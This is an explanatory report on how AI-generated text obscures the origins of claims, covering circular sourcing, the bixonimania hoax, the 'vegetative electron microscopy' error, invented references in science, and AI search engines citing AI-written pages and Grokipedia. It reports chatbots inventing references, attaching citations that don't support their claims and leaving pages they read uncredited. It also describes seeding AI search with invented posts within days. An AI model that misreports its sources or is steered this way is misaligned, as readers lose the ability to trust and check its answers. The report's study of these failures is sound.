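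Readers can look for the source of text copied word for word by searching for a distinctive sentence, since the oldest page that turns up is a candidate for the origin. But an LLM can rewrite an article in seconds so that no sentence matches the original. Two pages can also share an origin without either writer having seen the other's page, if both writers asked the same model the same question.

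Odd details sometimes survive rewriting. The number 16.2 appears both in the apartment measurements of microplastics and in the later paper on the airways, which suggests a connection even though the unit changed. But a model asked to simplify the text might round the number to 16 or leave it out.

### What five agreeing pages are worth

Circular sourcing misled readers long before LLMs, but it is harder to notice when an LLM has reworded the claim. A calculation shows how much confidence a reader can wrongly gain from it. Suppose a source publishes a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Finding the claim in one such source multiplies its odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

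Five independent sources multiply the odds by 4 five times over, which makes 1,024. If the five pages are all rewrites of one source, they multiply the odds by 4 in total, because the rewrites add no information. A reader usually doesn't know which of these is the case. If *c* is the probability that all five share one origin, then

factor = (*c* × 0.8 + (1 − *c*) × 0.8⁵) / (*c* × 0.2 + (1 − *c*) × 0.2⁵)

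The table shows the factor for several values of *c* and how much it would change the estimate of a reader who first thought the claim 10% likely.

| Chance that the five pages share one origin | Odds multiplied by | New probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 | 99% |
| 1% | 143 | 94% |
| 10% | 18 | 67% |
| 50% | 5.6 | 38% |
| 100% | 4 | 31% |

If copying is as likely as independence, the factor is close to the one for copying. Five independent sources would all publish a false claim only about 0.03% of the time, while one source and its copies would do so 20% of the time. So when five pages agree on something false, copying is almost always the reason, and even a small chance of copying removes most of the value of their agreement.

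Finding more pages that agree doesn't solve the problem. With *c* at 50%, three agreeing pages multiply the odds that the claim is true by 6.3, ten pages by 4.5 and twenty by 4.1. Independent sources would sometimes leave out even a true claim, so agreement among all twenty pages suggests that they aren't independent.

The calculation assumes that the reader chose the five sources before checking them. Someone who searches for the claim sees the pages that contain it but not those that omit it, so for that reader 1,024 is too high even if the sources are independent.

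When copies usually shared their wording, a reader who found five differently worded pages had some reason to put *c* near zero. Now that rewriting takes seconds, different wording is much weaker evidence that the pages are independent.

### Are links disappearing and errors spreading?

Dolezal and colleagues found no significant evidence in their monthly samples of new websites that pages link less or contain more errors as AI text spreads. Both changes might be expected if AI text cuts claims off from their sources. However, 69.9% of the US adults they surveyed leaned towards agreeing that articles increasingly give answers without linking to external sources, and most believed that they were coming across more false information.

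The researchers counted the links per 1,000 words on each page after removing menus, headers, footers and sidebars. They compared each month's average with the amount of AI text Pangram detected that month. Months with more AI text had slightly fewer links, with a correlation of −0.12 (*p* = 0.48). Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about half the time.

To measure accuracy, GPT-4o-mini extracted up to five checkable claims from each website. Fifty paid annotators then searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or subject to conflicting evidence. The error rate, the share of claims marked as refuted, was slightly lower in months with more AI text (correlation −0.19, *p* = 0.27).

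These results are evidence against a dramatic change, but the tests could easily have missed a moderate one. With about 33 monthly values, only a correlation of roughly a third or more would have counted as significant. If AI pages had a fifth fewer links than human ones, an AI share of 35% would lower the monthly average by only 7%, which ordinary variation between months could hide. The accuracy test covered at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month, because each annotator checked claims from only five.

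The error rate also leaves out the claims that matter most for tracing. If an annotator searched for the origin of a claim and found nothing, the right label was "not enough evidence", which didn't count as an error. The number of untraceable claims on the web could therefore grow without changing the error rate.

The link count has a similar gap, because it includes links to product pages and other articles on the same site as well as links to studies. Even a link placed as a citation may not support the sentence next to it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with links, then used an LLM to compare the claims with the cited pages. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported the specific claims only 39%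 to 77% of the time.

Of those 11 models, GPT-5 Mini gave the most citations but had the lowest rate of support. When the team raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%, while nearly all the links still worked. The method may exaggerate the failures, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. The models also date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better. But if someone published such a report as a web page, it would score well on a count of links even if many of its claims lacked support.

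### Ideas that lose their authors

AI text may omit the name of the person who first thought of a claim, even when the claim is true and easy to confirm. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine scholars who ask ChatGPT to help with an argument and like the paragraph they get. It closely follows an obscure 1975 paper by Smith, but they have never read Smith, so they don't cite her.

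How much blame the scholars deserve depends on how Smith's idea reached them. If they gave the model her paper, they were careless. If the model found it through a web search, they or the tool's designers could have kept the reference. If the idea came from the model's training, the paragraph has no reference to her paper, and the scholars and the model may both be unable to identify her. The Czech researcher Hlava, by contrast, eventually got his credit back because the German abstract still pointed to his article.

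If the scholars publish their prompts and the model's unedited text, they no longer take credit for an idea that isn't theirs, but Smith still gets no credit for it.

It is debatable whether the model has wronged Smith. Her paper is one among millions in the training data, and the model might have produced the same idea without it. Earp and colleagues accept this, but think a scholar whose work is well known in a small field has a stronger complaint, because that work probably did shape the output. They also point out that people have always passed on ideas whose sources they have forgotten. They think the main differences are that AI does this on a larger scale and that a forgetful person can take some of the blame. They don't count how often models pass on ideas this way, and a count would be hard to make because the cases that matter go unnoticed.

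Losing the source also affects people who don't care about credit. Suppose García found an error in Smith's argument in 1978 and Müller fixed the argument in 1981. A scholar who knows the idea is Smith's can find both papers, but someone who gets it from a model that doesn't name her may repeat the error and has no obvious way to find the correction.

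## How do errors from AI text enter sources that people trust?

Readers who can't trace a claim often trust it if a peer-reviewed journal printed it or a citation database lists the work behind it, because they presume somebody has checked. But a disease that researchers made up and a laboratory method that doesn't exist have both appeared in scientific journals, and investigators have worked out much of how they got there. References to works that nobody wrote are far more common. They are also easier to count than most AI errors, because a cited work either exists or doesn't.

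### Bixonimania

In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called "bixonimania", a darkening of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Few of the students she taught about LLMs knew how developers build them, and she wanted an example that would leave a visible trail from the web to a chatbot's answers. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts on Medium, where anyone can post, and two papers on a preprint server, which hosts studies that have not been peer-reviewed.

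The team made the hoax easy to spot. At least one paper contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The papers listed the "Galactic Triad" as a funder and thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". The ending "-mania" is used in psychiatry, so a doctor should have found it odd in the name of a skin condition.

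In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker later reported these replies in *Nature*. Some of the questions named the disease, but others only asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light, and the chatbots supplied the name.

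The word appears not to have existed before the team's first post in mid-March 2024, so any later mention must come from the team, directly or through other pages.

Chatbots that volunteered the name had most likely found the team's pages through a web search. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how training data shapes a model's answers, but the chatbots' replies came within weeks of the first post, and developers usually stop collecting training data months before they release a model. When the user supplied the name, the model could also have improvised from the question alone. The preprints may have mattered less than the story suggests, because the team posted them on 26 April and 6 May, and chatbots that repeated the claim before 26 April could only have got it from the blog posts.

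The experiment doesn't show how often chatbots repeat false medical claims. A search for a new word returns only the pages that contain it, and no doctor had yet written a page contradicting the team's. A false claim about a real disease would appear among thousands of better pages.

The invented disease appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* that November. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes, known medically as periorbital melanosis (POM), at a hospital in Mullana, India. They found that patients with more severe darkening spent longer looking at screens. In discussing this result, they called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". They added that research on its mechanism was under way, and cited the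 preprint from May.

It is unclear whether a chatbot was involved. The preprint's title contains "periorbital hyperpigmentation", a near-synonym for the condition the doctors were studying, so an ordinary keyword search could have found it. Banchhor and colleagues gave its authors, title and web address correctly, which suggests that they copied the reference from the preprint's page or from a chatbot that had searched the web, rather than from a model relying on its training data. Either way, people let the citation through even though the title ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design", which *Smithsonian* explains as "real B.S.", and the paper mentions the Starship Enterprise.

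*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* (Tangermann) reports that the journal acted only after *Nature* had contacted it. In Cureus' *Retraction* (2026), the editor-in-chief attributed the decision to three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and wrote that the staff no longer had confidence in "the accuracy or provenance of the work". The editor didn't identify the other two references, but one may be a review of the concept of stress, which the authors had cited for a sign of the thyroid disorder Graves' disease. The authors disagree with the retraction.

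Chatbots were still inconsistent two years after the hoax began. Shortly before *Nature* published its report in April 2026, ChatGPT told the journal that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later it described the disease as real. OpenAI responded that its technology had improved at providing accurate medical information. The preprint server has since removed both papers, and a search for the word now turns up articles about the hoax, so the question is easier for a chatbot to answer correctly today.

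### Vegetative electron microscopy

There is no such method as "vegetative electron microscopy", and investigators had to work backwards from the error to find its source. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way of imaging surfaces with a beam of electrons, while "vegetative" can describe bacteria that are growing rather than forming spores.

In November 2022, a Russian chemist using the pseudonym "Paralabrax clathratus" commented on a nonsense phrase on PubPeer, a site where readers discuss published papers. The chemist had found it in an article about breaking down ibuprofen in wastewater, published that year in Springer Nature's *Environmental Science and Pollution Research*. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for fraudulent papers, then searched Google Scholar and found more papers containing the phrase, mostly by authors from Iran. By February 2025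 the total was nearly two dozen, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*.

Magazinov suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a two-column article from 1959, in which "vegetative" in the left column stands directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that reads straight across the page would join them. He thought that perhaps an AI model had learned the phrase from text extracted this way, somebody had used the model to write a paper, and others in the same network had plagiarised it.

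Later that month Retraction Watch reported a simpler possible explanation, a typo in Farsi. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) presents evidence of both errors. Two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* had been digitised with their columns run together, and two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 had used the phrase in English captions and abstracts.

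A Farsi typo explains the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in published papers better than a scan that misread a column break does. OpenAI released GPT-3, the earliest model known to produce the phrase, in 2020, so it can't have written the papers from 2017 and 2019. A bad scan could have misled writers in any country, but most of the papers have Iranian authors. When the publisher MDPI corrected another article containing the phrase, it changed the wording to "scanning electron microscopy", which is what the writers would have meant if they had confused the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative".

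The Queensland team then tested whether models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the old papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently wrote "vegetative electron microscopy", while two older models, GPT-2 and BERT, didn't. The 17 most likely completions from a version of GPT-3.5 all contained the phrase. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The team compared what the developers had published about their training data and identified Common Crawl, the web archive that Pew and Graphite sampled, as the most likely route into the models. They could do this for GPT-3 only because OpenAI had named the archive in its paper on the model.

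The test supports only part of Magazinov's theory, though Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* presents it as apparent proof. The prompts came from the scanned papers, so the results suggest the models had memorised the bad scans. They don't show a model would use the phrase when a chemist asked for help with a methods section. The comparison with GPT-2 and BERT is also a weak way to date the error, because those models are much smaller than GPT-3 and smaller models memorise less.

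Plagiarism and mistranslation could, without AI, account for many of the papers. The ibuprofen article appeared before ChatGPT. Nicholas Wise, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, matched it to a 2022 Telegram advertisement in Farsi that offered places on its author list, which suggests it came from a paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale. Snoswell and colleagues note that the phrase became more frequent in the 2020s, but only 22 papers in total contained it by April 2025, so a few active plagiarists could have caused the rise. An investigator would need the authors' drafts or transcripts to establish that an LLM put the phrase into a particular paper.

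Editors then gave the error more authority. In February 2024, the Elsevier journal *Industrial Crops and Products* published an article containing the phrase, and the article's senior author was an editor at the journal. An Elsevier spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the editor-in-chief was "content" to read it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The article, however, was describing cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier eventually issued a correction. Springer Nature had retracted the ibuprofen article in 2024, citing non-standard phrases among its concerns.

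Anyone who looked up the phrase between those two decisions would have found a major publisher defending it. The phrase is also hard to remove from training data. A filter that discarded every page containing it would also discard the articles that explain the mistake, and developers can only filter errors that somebody has already noticed.

### Counting the references that lead nowhere

Both terms were strange enough for a reader to notice. A non-existent reference (also called a ghost or phantom reference) cites a work that nobody wrote. It is usually harder to notice because it looks like any other reference, with a plausible title and often the names of real researchers. The reference to the bixonimania preprint, by contrast, accurately cited a fake study. A librarian can find and read a fake study, but a search for a non-existent one turns up nothing, or only other papers that cite it.

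In experiments between 2023 and 2025 that asked models for references, the share of invented references in the unedited output ranged from 19.9% to 91.4%, depending on the model and the subject. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many invented references remain in scientific papers after authors, moderators and reviewers have had a chance to remove them.

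The team extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers posted or published since 2020. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles. The team searched for each reference's title in an index built from two large scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of references. They then used GPT-4o-mini to discard references to non-academic material such as news stories, and to extract titles that the software had garbled. A second search left 1.54% unmatched, which they looked up in Google Scholar.

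Some references stayed unmatched even in papers written before LLMs were in common use, because of formatting errors or because no database lists the work. The team therefore didn't label any single reference as invented. They took the rate from before ChatGPT, which had been fairly stable through late 2022, as the normal level of error, and treated the excess as the work of LLMs:

invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share expected from the years before LLMs

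The table gives their estimates for August 2025, the last month of the arXiv data.

| Collection | References examined | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to December, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. This number is extrapolated both over the last months of the year and from a sample, so its order of magnitude is more reliable than its exact digits. Nearly two-thirds of August's total comes from PubMed Central, where the team examined one paper in ten and evidently scaled up the result. Twelve months at August's rate would give about 153,000.

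Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound, and their method supports this. They checked only whether a title exists, so a real title attached to the wrong claim counted as valid. They also accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title, even if the team found no copy of the work. An invented reference that several papers had already cited would therefore count as valid.

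The method could also overestimate the number of references invented by LLMs, because it attributes to them anything that raised the unmatched share after 2022, such as a growing habit of citing works that databases don't list. Several findings make LLMs the likelier cause. arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of LLM writing also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern held for individual papers. The rates were highest in social science and computer science, where researchers use LLMs heavily.

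The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, although researchers had started using LLMs for writing by early 2023. The team suggests that the rise came later because it followed the arrival of AI search and research assistants that collect citations automatically. They didn't test this explanation, and it is a little surprising, since a model that can search the web can look up real citations instead of inventing them.

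Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. In the arXiv data, the share of papers with up to 10% of references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Authors probably ask a model for sources, receive a mixture of real and invented ones, and don't look up every one. If a small group of people producing wholly fake papers were responsible, the second share would have risen more than the first.

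Papers with invented references tended to come from less experienced researchers. On arXiv, the last authors of these papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than the last authors of comparable papers. The invented references tended to credit successful people. When the names matched real researchers, those researchers had 69% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. A prominent scholar thus gains citations for work they never did, while someone who wrote a relevant but obscure paper, like Smith in the example by Earp and colleagues, gains none.

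### What moderators and reviewers catch

Staff and volunteers at arXiv screen submissions before posting them, with the help of automated tools, but they don't set out to check references. Among 30,981 rejected manuscripts, Zhao and colleagues found invented references at 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. They estimate that 78.8% of all invented references still passed moderation.

The two figures are consistent because accepted manuscripts far outnumber rejected ones. If the 4.5-fold difference held throughout, the rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all references and 21% of the invented ones. Moderators were removing invented references at nearly four times the rate expected by chance, probably because manuscripts with careless references tend to have other faults that moderators do look for.

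Peer review by journals removed fewer invented references. The team followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and reported that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This figure could be too high for two reasons. Journals may have rejected some preprints because of their references, and the sample includes only published papers. The team also can't tell which individual references are invented, so some of those that survived may be real works that no database lists, which an author would have no reason to delete.

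Higher-impact journals gave limited protection against invented references. In PubMed Central, rates were markedly lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and markedly higher in the bottom tenth, but in between they varied from 0.11% to 0.24% without a clear trend. Reviewers concentrate on methods and arguments and seldom look up every reference. The reviewers of the microplastics paper similarly let through its sentence about the credit card.

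### How an invented work gets a record

A careful reader might look up a doubtful reference in Google Scholar, find an entry with dozens of citations and stop there. The librarian Aaron Tay explains why that isn't enough in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. The operator of a citation index collects scholarly documents. Software then extracts the references from each one, tries to match them to documents in the collection, and counts each document's matches to get its citation count.

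When a reference matches no document in its index, Google Scholar creates an entry from the reference itself and puts "[CITATION]" in front of the title. The entry has no abstract and usually no link, because Google has not found the document, but Google Scholar counts citations to it as it does for any other entry. Tay suspects that Google creates these entries only after several papers have cited the same work. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to show only references they can match.

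These entries are useful because many real works exist only in print or behind barriers that Google's software can't pass. Tay's blog posts have [CITATION] entries because scholars have cited them. But an entry for a rare printed book looks the same as one for a book that doesn't exist.

One such entry, with 43 citations, credits the education researchers Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva with a work they never wrote. They exposed it on Bluesky. Because the pair did publish on similar topics in 2019 and 2020, a scholar who checked only whether the authors exist and work on the subject would have missed the error. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* (2026) summarises a blog post in which Williamson uses Google Scholar to follow the citations of an article he never wrote, which papers continue to treat as a source.

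Tay found that some of the papers citing the nonexistent work are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and he thinks older GPT models are unlikely to have invented it. People can create a ghost reference without any software, by merging two similar papers into one, misremembering a title or copying somebody else's mistake. Tay cites a 2003 estimate that only about 20% of those who cite a paper have read it. Careless copying of this kind kept the nineteenth-century "Dr O. Uplavici", an author who never existed, in citations for fifty years.

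Tay adds that the citing papers come from very poor sources, so their dates may be wrong, since a journal can print any date on an article. Yet later in the same post he treats the citations from 2019 as proof that the problem predates generative AI, despite his doubts about the dates. A dated copy of one of those papers in the Wayback Machine would settle the question for this reference.

Whoever created it, the reference now misleads chatbots as well. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the work. It said that the work existed and pointed to a page from another journal, which only cited the nonexistent work. The paid version, which reasons for longer, sometimes found the Bluesky post and recognised the work as fake, but its answer changed with the wording of the question. The free version treated a citation as evidence that the work existed, as a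 person might on seeing its 43 citations, although none of the citing authors can have seen the work.

Asking a chatbot to check references can introduce errors into them. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* describes a paper in the journal *DARU* that cited an article under the name of a Retraction Watch co-founder, who hadn't written it. One of the paper's authors blamed the error on having asked ChatGPT to make sure the references contained no mistakes. The authors had disclosed using an AI tool for "partial language editing" and had stated that they reviewed the content.

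Tay describes a design, used by some academic search tools, that prevents models from inventing references. The tool gives every passage in its database an identifying code, and the model cites a passage by writing only its code after a sentence. An ordinary program then checks that the code belongs to a passage the tool retrieved, and replaces it with the full reference from the database. Since the model never writes an author or a title, it can't make one up. The model can still attach a code to a claim that the passage doesn't support. The design also needs a database of known works, which a chatbot searching the open web doesn't have.

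Even a good citation database may link an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title if its matching software is too lenient. The real paper gains a citation, and a reader who follows the link finds a genuine study that may have nothing to do with the claim.

Tay wrote that nobody had good data on how much AI had increased the number of ghost references, but Zhao and colleagues have since provided some. They also counted references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. The rate of these references has climbed steeply since 2024 in all four collections. This makes their own method less reliable for future use, because a check that accepts repeated citations as evidence will approve an invented title more often as more papers repeat it.

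It is less clear whether models learn particular ghost references from their training data and repeat them. Zhao and colleagues expect this to happen, because developers train models on the same open papers. Tay doubts that it explains today's ghost references, since any one false reference is a tiny fraction of the training text, though he knows of no test of this. The column-break error suggests that models can retain a very rare mistake, but the researchers got models to produce it by entering the text around it. Researchers could use the same approach to test ghost references, comparing how often models produce known old ones with how often they produce invented titles that no one has cited.

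### Outside science

Invented references have also appeared in official documents. Zhao and colleagues point to reports of fake citations in a US government report on children's health and of AI errors in a court filing by a leading American law firm. Retraction Watch found its two co-founders cited in a fake reference in a report on research integrity that the Australian government had commissioned.

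These cases came to light because references have a fixed form and somebody looked them up. Zhao and colleagues argue that similar errors are probably more common in government reports, legal documents, company records and journalism than in science, because those fields have weaker systems for checking. That is plausible, but they measured only science, and errors could be less common in legal filings because opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look up every case cited, which peer reviewers lack.

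A false statement without a reference is harder to trace, though people occasionally succeed. When Google's AI advised people to put glue on pizza, the news site 404 Media traced the advice to a Reddit post, which Freethink points out was a joke. Reddit readers could judge the advice by the author's username and the replies around the post, but Google's answer repeated it without that context.

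## Do AI search engines cite AI-written pages?

An AI search engine retrieves pages from the open web and links to some of them in its answers. ChatGPT with web search on, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews above Google's ordinary results all work this way. If an LLM wrote the linked page, a reader who follows the link to check the answer is checking it against more AI-generated text.

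### From question to links

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI search engines usually answer a question. Software rewrites the question as search queries and sends them to a web index. A program called a reranker scores the returned pages for relevance and credibility, and the LLM writes its answer from the best passages. The companies reveal little about how they choose sources, so researchers mostly study the engines by asking them questions and recording the links in their answers.

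An AI-written page can enter at the search step if it is in the index and matches the query, and a page written by an LLM to answer a common question will probably match that question well. The later steps may even favour AI text. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises a study by Kakimov and colleagues of AI Overviews on "your money or your life" questions, Google's term for topics such as health and finance. The Overviews cited AI-written documents more often than human-written ones, even after the team allowed for each document's search ranking.

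Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that nearly 30% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of results displayed with them. The cited domains were more credible than the first-page ones, but the cited pages didn't support 11.0% of the 98,020 claims the team checked. The quality of the sources was only weakly related to how faithfully the Overviews reported them.

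### An audit of 26,266 links

Allaham and Diakopoulos tested two detectors, as described earlier, to prepare for an audit of four engines. They wanted questions that people really ask, so for politics and health they took 432 English questions relevant to the United States from a public collection of conversations with AI search engines from spring 2025. The collection's only environmental questions were about the weather, so they added 280 that people had asked a 2023 climate science chatbot, whose users were mostly in France.

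A script typed the 712 questions into the public websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. About 91% of the 2,848 answers had links, which led to 26,266 different addresses. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. The others were mostly PDFs, images, videos and pages that had disappeared or blocked access. Pangram's detector rated 3,056 of the 19,154 pages (16%) as "likely" or "highly likely" to be AI-written.

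| Engine | Different pages cited | Judged AI-written | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 6,007 | 1,614 | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 5,168 | 782 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 5,636 | 472 | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 10,453 | 765 | 7.3% |

The reported shares for Copilot and Perplexity don't match the counts, which give 26.9% and 8.4%, but the engines rank in the same order either way. The counts of cited pages include pages the team couldn't read, so the shares are too low. If ChatGPT's pages were as readable as the rest, about 10% of those tested were AI-written.

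Allaham and Diakopoulos call 16% a lower bound because they used Pangram, the detector that had missed slightly more AI text in their tests, and left out 283 pages that it rated "possibly AI". If Pangram missed AI-written cited pages as often as it missed articles from known AI news sites, the true share would be about 23%.

The bound holds only for the pages the researchers tested. PDFs and videos may well contain less AI text than ordinary web pages, and if none of the 7,112 unread addresses were AI-written, AI-written pages would make up 11.6% of all cited addresses. In one passage the researchers round their 16% result up to "approximately one in five", but it is closer to one in six.

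The paper is inconsistent about which topic has the highest share of AI-written pages. Its introduction names the environment, but its detailed figures show 16.3% for health, 13.3% for the environment and 11% for politics. The environment has the highest count (1,633 pages) because the engines gave more links on those questions. The paper also reports 257 politics and 175 health questions in one place and the reverse in another. This makes any per-question figure uncertain but doesn't affect the shares, which depend on the number of pages. The environmental questions also came from a different group of users, so topic may not fully explain the differences.

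Some cited websites appear to consist entirely of AI text. Pangram flagged all 62 cited pages from iere.org and all 41 from biologyinsights.com, but only 15 of 1,180 from Wikipedia. It also flagged 44 of 1,078 pages from PubMed Central. Allaham and Diakopoulos classify that site as a government source, but it hosts journal articles, so any AI text there probably came from the researchers who wrote them. The 35 domains with the most AI-written pages accounted for a quarter of all such pages, and two-thirds of the 1,754 domains with any had just one, so blocking the worst sites would help only a little.

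The audit examined who or what wrote the pages, but not whether they were accurate, whether they named their sources, or how much each one influenced the answer. The researchers also didn't run the same questions through an ordinary search engine, so the 16% figure can't be used to tell whether AI engines favor AI-written pages or just encounter them often. They checked 200 of the flagged pages for a statement about AI use and found none, so readers who followed those links would not have learned that an AI had probably written the text.

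*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) reports a much higher share than the audit's 7.3%. Druck and Smith, who work at Graphite, the marketing agency that counted AI-written articles, classified 38.9% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in January 2026 as AI-written, and 42.7% in June. They used a different detector, GPTZero, and counted its "mixed" verdicts as AI. Most of their questions asked for the best product, business or place of some kind, which are the searches that marketers write articles for. On more general questions, the January share was 20.6%. The share therefore depends heavily on what people ask, and a single percentage for "AI search" is hard to interpret without the list of questions.

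### How easily a new page gets in

Many of the cited pages are on sites where anyone can open an account. Liu and colleagues tested whether ordinary posts on such sites, drafted with the help of an LLM, could appear in the answers of ten Chinese- and English-language AI search engines. They invented a concept that did not yet exist on the web and posted about it from normal accounts. Within seven days, eight of the ten engines had cited the posts. The team reported the weakness to those affected and found that companies already sell this kind of placement.

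As with bixonimania, the invented concept had no competing pages, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that a few posts could reliably change the answer to an established question. The speed is the useful finding for somebody tracing a claim, because a link in an AI answer may lead to a page only a few days old.

### Pages read but not credited

The audit could include only the pages that the engines linked to. An engine may read other pages and not mention them. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, studied this "attribution gap" in about 14,000 answers from search-enabled models, collected in March and April 2025:

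gap = relevant pages read − pages cited

Many answers had no gap, while others had large ones, so the team estimated the average in two parts. One is the chance that an answer has any gap, and the other is the typical size of a gap when there is one:

average gap = P(gap > 0) × average size of the gaps above zero

On a standard question for which the model reads five pages, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar models were each estimated to leave about three relevant pages uncredited. Sonar actually read about ten pages per question and cited three or four, which is a larger gap. OpenAI's GPT-4o had almost no gap, but Strauss and colleagues think this is because its logs list little beyond the pages it cites.

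According to the logs, Gemini answered 34% of the questions without fetching any page, and GPT-4o answered 24% that way. Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers. That figure is out of date for Gemini's website, where answers in the later audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos had 7.3 links on average. The earlier data also came from a developer interface, which may show links differently.

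When models from the same company answered identical questions, reading ten extra pages added between two and four and a half links, depending on the model. Strauss and colleagues conclude that this difference results from design choices rather than technical limits.

Their measure depends on logs that the companies supply. These may list pages that made no difference to the answer, which would exaggerate the gap, or leave out pages that did. The gap still limits what the audit's 16% covers, because its sample would miss any AI-written page that shaped an answer but wasn't linked.

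### Grokipedia

Some of the AI-written pages cited in chatbots' answers come from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), xAI's language model Grok writes and revises the articles and selects their citations. Grok copied hundreds of thousands of articles from Wikipedia, whose licence allows this, and added material from elsewhere. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia cites a smaller share of reliable sources and a larger share of unreliable ones than Wikipedia does, based on the ratings that Wikipedia's editors give to sources.

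Grokipedia's references don't always contain the facts they are attached to. In *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2025) found that the entry on the singer Feist mentioned a death that wasn't in the article it cited. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, PolitiFact's founder, Adair (2026), found 32 errors in the entry on himself, though only seven seemed to be pure invention. A second entry merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Both entries were labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Adair still thinks Grokipedia finds details and context that Wikipedia lacks.

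*The Guardian* found that ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, cited Grokipedia, a machine-written encyclopedia, on some sensitive subjects. According to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, these included the Iranian government's ties to a telecoms company and the historian Richard Evans, an expert witness in a Holocaust denier's libel case. ChatGPT didn't cite Grokipedia when asked about media bias against Donald Trump. OpenAI replied that the model draws on "a broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints" and that filters reduce the risk of links associated with severe harm, but didn't address whether a machine-written encyclopedia should count as one of those sources. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that material from the site has also appeared in answers from Anthropic's Claude.

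Grokipedia supplies a small share of chatbots' citations. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) counted about 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, using data from Law's employer, the search-data company Ahrefs. Profound, another firm, put Grokipedia's share of ChatGPT's daily citations at 0.01% to 0.02%, according to the news site Storyboard18. But Wikipedia had 1,615 times as much search traffic as Grokipedia and only 70 times as many AI citations, so Grokipedia reaches people through chatbots far more than you would expect from its visitor numbers. These counts are from early 2026. *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) described a fall in its visibility that February, in Google and reportedly in ChatGPT too.

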